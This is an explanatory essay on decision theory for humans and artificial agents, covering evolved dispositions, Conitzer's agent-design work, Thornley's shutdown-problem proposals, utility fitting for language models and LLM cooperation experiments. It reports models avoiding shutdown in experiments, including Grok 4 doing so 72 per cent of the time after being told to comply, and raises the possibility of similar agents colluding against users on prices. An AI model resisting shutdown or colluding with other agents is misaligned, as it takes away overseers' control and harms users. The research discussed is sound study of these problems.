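(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

He should leave it alone, and he doesn't need Gauthier's principle to see why. He can treat his upbringing as he would expert advice. If he moves to another continent, where the reluctance is right only half the time, it gives him no evidence, and the chance of poison is 0.3, the same as on his own judgement alone. The reluctance would also be poor evidence if his parents had only wanted to keep the best mushrooms for themselves.

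An agent also needs to know how its disposition was supposed to help it. Suppose a man's parents brought him up never to give money to muggers, because muggers avoid people like that. If a mugger is now holding a knife to his throat, the disposition has already failed to keep this mugger away, so his upbringing is no evidence that refusing is safe. Likewise, even if a very good designer chose a policy of refusing blackmail, that doesn't show that refusing will turn out well for someone who has already received the threat.

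Natural selection needs more careful checking than the man's parents. Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for drugs and other ways of improving on human nature. They compare evolution to a great engineer and ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved that way. There may be a good answer if conditions have changed so that evolution's trade-offs no longer suit us, if we value something other than reproductive success, or if evolution couldn't have produced the change. If none of these applies, we have reason to leave the design alone.

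A person might wonder whether to trust her craving for cake. Her ancestors often went hungry, so a taste for high-calorie food and a tendency to store fat helped them survive. If she lives in a rich country, she is more at risk from obesity and diabetes than from hunger. She may also care about being healthy at eighty, which probably mattered much less for how many descendants her ancestors left.

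Selection has also had little time to adjust to cheap cake. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of a recessive mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent. It would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. That is 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, much longer than cheap cake has existed.

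The craving is therefore poor evidence that she should eat the cake. It would be better evidence if she were lost in the mountains with little food, because her situation would be more like her ancestors'. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the test doesn't determine what she should do about the craving. Learning to dislike unhealthy food might be safer than suppressing her appetite in general, since being underweight is dangerous too.

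The test would give her more reason to trust her tiredness if she wanted to take stimulants and sleep four hours a night. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that scientists don't fully understand. Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution when we can't explain why we didn't evolve a trait that looks useful. They mention mice engineered to have better memories, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. So she has some reason to go to bed even if she can't say what harm staying up would do.

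## Which theory of choice to use for artificial agents

An engineer can use decision theory to build an agent that chooses in a certain way, and a researcher can use it to describe an agent somebody else built, by working out which beliefs and preferences would explain its behaviour. The engineer succeeds if the agent serves her aims, and the researcher succeeds if his description fits what the agent does and predicts what it will do next. Neither success shows that the agent chooses rationally. An engineer might have good reasons to build a robot that takes Left in MacAskill's Bomb case, and a researcher might correctly predict that choice, but they could still disagree about whether the robot should take Left.

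### What a designer has to choose

Economists usually treat people's preferences, beliefs and identities as given. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people who design AI systems have to choose all three.

A program that matches kidney donors with patients, for example, needs instructions on how much weight to give each patient. Conitzer suggests asking many people for comparisons, such as whether saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another, and combining their answers into one consistent set of preferences.

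The designer also has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Self-driving cars of the same make may share data and software updates, so we could think of the whole fleet as one agent. But a buyer may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. Conitzer points out that the boundaries needn't be the same for every purpose. Cars could share all their data and still protect their own passengers first, or they could protect everyone equally without sharing any data.

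Wanting an agent's beliefs to be as accurate as possible may not settle what it should believe. Conitzer describes a car that takes control only when its driver gets into a dangerous situation, and keeps no record of having done so. Half the drivers are careful and get into one such situation, and half are careless and get into two. When the car takes control, its credence that the driver is careful could be 1/2, since half of all drivers are. Or it could be 1/3, since 100 careful drivers and 100 careless ones would lead to 300 interventions, only 100 of them with careful drivers. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem and disagree about the answer.

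Which credence the designer should install depends on the car's decision theory. We can adapt a bet from Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* to the car. Each time the car takes control, it can accept a gamble that gains 11 if the driver is careful and loses 10 if not. A car that always accepts gains 11 with a careful driver and loses 20 with a careless one, so it loses 4.5 on average.

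| Credence that the driver is careful | Theory | Expected value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 = 0.5 | Accept |
| 1/2 | EDT | 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 20 = −4.5 | Refuse |
| 1/3 | CDT | 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 10 = −3 | Refuse |
| 1/3 | EDT | 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 20 = −9.7 | Refuse |

EDT doubles the loss because accepting now is evidence that the car accepts the other time too. A car that follows EDT with a credence of 1/3 refuses this gamble, but it is too cautious in general. If the gain were 25, always accepting would earn 2.5 on average, and this car would still refuse. Conitzer suggests that designers may not need to settle the philosophical question if they combine either credence with a suitable decision theory. But he has also shown that in some more complicated cases, following EDT's apparent recommendation guarantees a loss.

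### Two copies with one owner

Suppose a woman runs two copies of a program, and the copies can't communicate with each other. Each copy either cooperates or defects, and she keeps everything they earn. The first number in each pair is the first copy's earnings.

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First copy defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

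If each copy follows CDT and tries to maximise its own earnings, both defect, and the owner gets 2. She would get 6 if both cooperated.

She could give each copy the goal of maximising their total earnings. If the other copy cooperates, cooperating brings in a total of 6 and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating brings in 5 and defecting 2. So each copy cooperates even if it follows CDT. This works even if the copies aren't alike. If a fault makes one of them defect, the other still cooperates, and the owner gets 5.

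But she has to specify the goal carefully. Conitzer gives an example of two agents who each choose a level of quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They care mostly about the quality of the whole service, which is set by the lower of the two levels, but each also benefits slightly from choosing a lower level than the other. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112, so the other has a reason to drop to 80, and so on until both choose 0 and get 11. They lose about nine-tenths of what they could have had, even though their goals are almost the same.

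Alternatively, the owner could treat the copies as one agent that chooses both acts. This agent compares totals of 6, 5, 5 and 2 and has both copies cooperate. A single agent can also give the copies different jobs. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator earns 8 instead of 5. The best plan is then to have one copy defect and the other cooperate, for a total of 8. Two identical copies with no way to tell themselves apart can't arrange this. They do best if each cooperates with a probability of 3/4, which earns a total of 6.5 on average. However, controlling the copies as one agent may require shared data or a plan made in advance, which the owner may be unwilling or unable to provide.

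Or she could leave each copy selfish and replace CDT with EDT or FDT. With the original payoffs, a copy that expects the other to make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. This depends on how alike the copies are. Suppose an EDT copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability *m*. Cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so it cooperates only if *m* is above 5/7. If it learns that a fault has made the other copy defect, it defects too, and the owner gets 2.

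Changing the goal or combining the agents therefore seems better when both copies have the same owner, while a new decision theory is more useful when they have different owners. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make meeting on the road, each acting for its own passenger. Each does better by driving aggressively whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. A buyer may not want her car to give a stranger's interests the same weight as her own. She could still benefit from a car that drives defensively on the grounds that the other car, running the same algorithm, is sure to do the same.

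Conitzer thinks there is something right about this reasoning, but he doesn't endorse FDT. He notes that on any of these theories, a company that writes the software for both cars can commit them to driving defensively. But FDT goes much further. Suppose a perfect predictor pays an agent $100 if the agent would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. According to Conitzer, FDT recommends the disastrous act even if the agent first hears of the offer after the predictor has decided not to pay, which he finds unacceptable.

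CDT has problems with predictors too. In an example by Oesterheld and Conitzer, an agent may buy one of two boxes for $1. A predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time has put $3 in each box she expected the agent not to buy. The probabilities the agent assigns to her having predicted each box can't add up to more than 1, so it must think at least one box has at least an even chance of containing the money. For an agent that follows CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so it buys. But any box it buys contains the money only a quarter of the time, so it loses 25 cents on average. If the predictor offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, the agent will pay to avoid its own later choice, though it could have refused both offers at no cost.

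Conitzer recommends starting with theories for particular settings and building up from them. For instance, some security programs already compute the best strategy to commit to, without relying on a general answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Agents that don't resist being switched off

A designer may also want an agent's preferences to depart from the usual theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that can be switched off. *The Shutdown Problem* describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

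An agent that wants to make paperclips can usually make more if it runs for longer, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Making the agent exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one would be a fragile fix, because it would resist shutdown if the long life became even slightly better and seek shutdown if the short one did.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. He defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second. Without a preference, it chooses at random.

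He compares this with choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. We can't represent her choices by giving each flavour a single number, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint, though she prefers one to the other. Her preferences are "incomplete", which standard expected utility theory doesn't allow.

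Suppose the paperclip-maker can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip at the start. Thornley gives these figures.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes a late shutdown more likely. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because doing so is better in both cases.

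Thornley argues that this agent won't resist shutdown at random, even though it chooses at random between short and long lives. A competent agent in the real world never faces such a clear choice, he says, because whatever it does, every possible length has some probability. Someone with no preference between flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely, and Thornley argues that his agent similarly won't give anything up to make a longer life more likely. This argument applies only when the agent would have to give something up to resist.

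Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that his agent has no preference between the long life and the short one. So the agent, unlike a tax-dodger who wants to stay out of jail, isn't ignoring a way to get something it wants.

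A more familiar objection is that people can exploit incomplete preferences. Suppose someone with mint chocolate chip ice cream swaps it for pistachio, and then swaps the pistachio for plain mint. She had no preference against either swap, but she ends up with ice cream she likes less than what she started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill the gaps in its preferences, and might then resist shutdown. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the worry that incomplete preferences "want to complete".

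Thornley replies that the agent can use McClennen's resolute choice. It plans never to end up with plain mint after giving up mint with chips, and it keeps to the plan. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley thinks this objection hardly matters for his purpose, because a designer only needs to be able to build an agent that sticks to its plans. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more formal defence, with theorems meant to show that agents with such preferences needn't choose strategies that are worse by their own standards.

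This is a good reply to the objection that the agent will inevitably lose money. It doesn't show that the agent's preferences are rational. Thornley doesn't need to show that, but he needs the agent to keep those preferences once it is intelligent enough to examine them.

Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from remembering which lengths they chose before. They then have to randomise to do well. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this on agents that collect coins in small grids, and that the agents scored close to the maximum for both randomising and usefulness.

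Thorstad objects to how Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life, or extend its life and collect ten. An ordinary agent extends its life and gets ten. Thornley's agent does so half the time and averages 5.5. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with the best agent that lives equally long. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. He thinks the loss may not be worth accepting, since he isn't convinced that the shutdown problem is so hard. A person's urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences might comply for that reason.

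*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also uses incomplete preferences, but they belong to the person the agent is helping. Companies often train language models by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. If she can't compare them but has to pick one, she may pick differently the next time. She will then look irrational to the agent, which can give it less reason to leave decisions to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the agent to allow for options she can't compare, and to keep track of how uncertain it is about what she wants.

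Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. Suppose complying with it is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 150. An agent that simply adds up values will ignore the instruction, and raising the value of compliance to 1,000 helps only until a task worth more comes along. Their agent instead compares options by compliance first and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can outweigh compliance. This rule must be applied carefully when the agent is uncertain, because an agent that always chose the option with the highest probability of compliance might spend all its time checking that nobody had pressed the button.

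### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers who study finished models often rely on the same kind of forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, asked which they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

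They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

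The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. For the largest models, the probability that a triple of options formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, was below 1 per cent. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, so this is strong evidence of consistency. The larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utilities of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

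These results suggest that the models' answers aren't arbitrary, and that a researcher can use some of them to predict others. In Kacelnik's terms, the models are close to rational in the economist's sense. This doesn't show that they reason well, because a program that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would never have cyclic preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly.

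Combining the two orders can also mislead, because it makes a model that always picks whichever option comes first look indifferent. A model that can't compare two outcomes may look indifferent too, as Benavoli and colleagues' argument suggests. Researchers could test for this by slightly improving one outcome. An indifferent model should then prefer the improved outcome, but a model that can't compare them may keep choosing at random.

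Some of the most striking results depend on further calculations. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such a preference if asked directly. They got this figure by fitting the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference between their *b*s divided by *a*. When *a* is 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in that difference would double or halve the rate. The figure is a reason to investigate how the model treats people from different countries, but it doesn't record any decision about their lives.

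A utility function can also fit some of an agent's choices while others violate the usual theory. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Someone with such a curve might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. She will then change her mind as the day approaches.

Studies of shutdown show that researchers can easily infer the wrong preference from behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time, which might suggest a preference for survival. But when told to comply, one of the three never avoided shutdown and another did so only 2 per cent of the time, while Grok 4 still did so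 72 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and all of them complied. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to have come from trying to finish the task under unclear instructions.

### Which decision theory a language model follows

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a model follows CDT or EDT, because the two theories can agree about how good every outcome is. Researchers therefore ask models about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Oesterheld and colleagues found in earlier work that more capable models tended to favour EDT more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.7.

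This trend isn't good evidence for EDT. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also become more alike in their preferences, and they suspect this happens because the models learn from much of the same text. The models' views on decision theory might have a similar source. A model can also favour a theory in discussion without acting on it.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They collected ten answers at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, first reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time when the similarity was 80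 per cent, but never when it was 100.

To find out why, Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the models' written reasoning for seventeen kinds of justification. It often found attempts to maximise the model's own payoff, but rarely found concern for the two players' total payoff. As the similarity increased, it found more arguments that similar reasoners would reach the same decision. So the models mostly seemed to cooperate for the reason a selfish copy following EDT would, rather than because they had adopted the owner's goal. This is only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer.

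Even a clear pattern of cooperation doesn't identify a model's decision theory, because cooperation also depends on what the model believes. Most models that treated the similarity score as a probability assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, but a few assumed that the other player would do the opposite of what they did. The table applies these assumptions to the owner's two copies, using EDT and the original payoffs. It also includes the case where a copy that doesn't match cooperates.

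| If the other copy doesn't match, it will | Cooperate if the chance of a match is above |
|---|---|
| Defect | 1/3 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 |
| Do the opposite | 5/7 |

A copy that defects when the chance of a match is 60 per cent might therefore follow CDT, or it might follow EDT and expect the other copy to do the opposite when they don't match. A researcher can't tell which theory it follows without finding out what it expects. McKay and Efferson's deer presents a similar difficulty, since it might run because it overestimates the chance of a wolf or because it exaggerates the harm.

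Kundu and colleagues built a formal model of this kind of reasoning, in which a player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b*. The players reason independently when *b* is 0, as in standard game theory, and as exact copies when *b* is 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome once *b* is above 1/2. They offer the model as a description of how language models behave, and they say it probably can't settle how an ideally rational agent should choose, since someone who accepts CDT would reject its main assumption.

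The experiments also give designers reason for caution. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from various tests, including two based on coin tosses and die rolls. Only two recognised that scores from these random tests were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. People can make a similar mistake, since they tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

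The similarity scores the models gave each other weren't reliable either. When Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When a model instead estimated the similarity itself after reading the other's answers and reasoning, the scores were much higher and cooperation became common.

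An owner whose program cooperates with anything that seems similar could therefore lose money to someone who fakes a high score. Accurate scores could also cause problems. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or other people. If two rival shops use similar programs to set prices, both programs might keep prices high, which could benefit the owners but not the customers.
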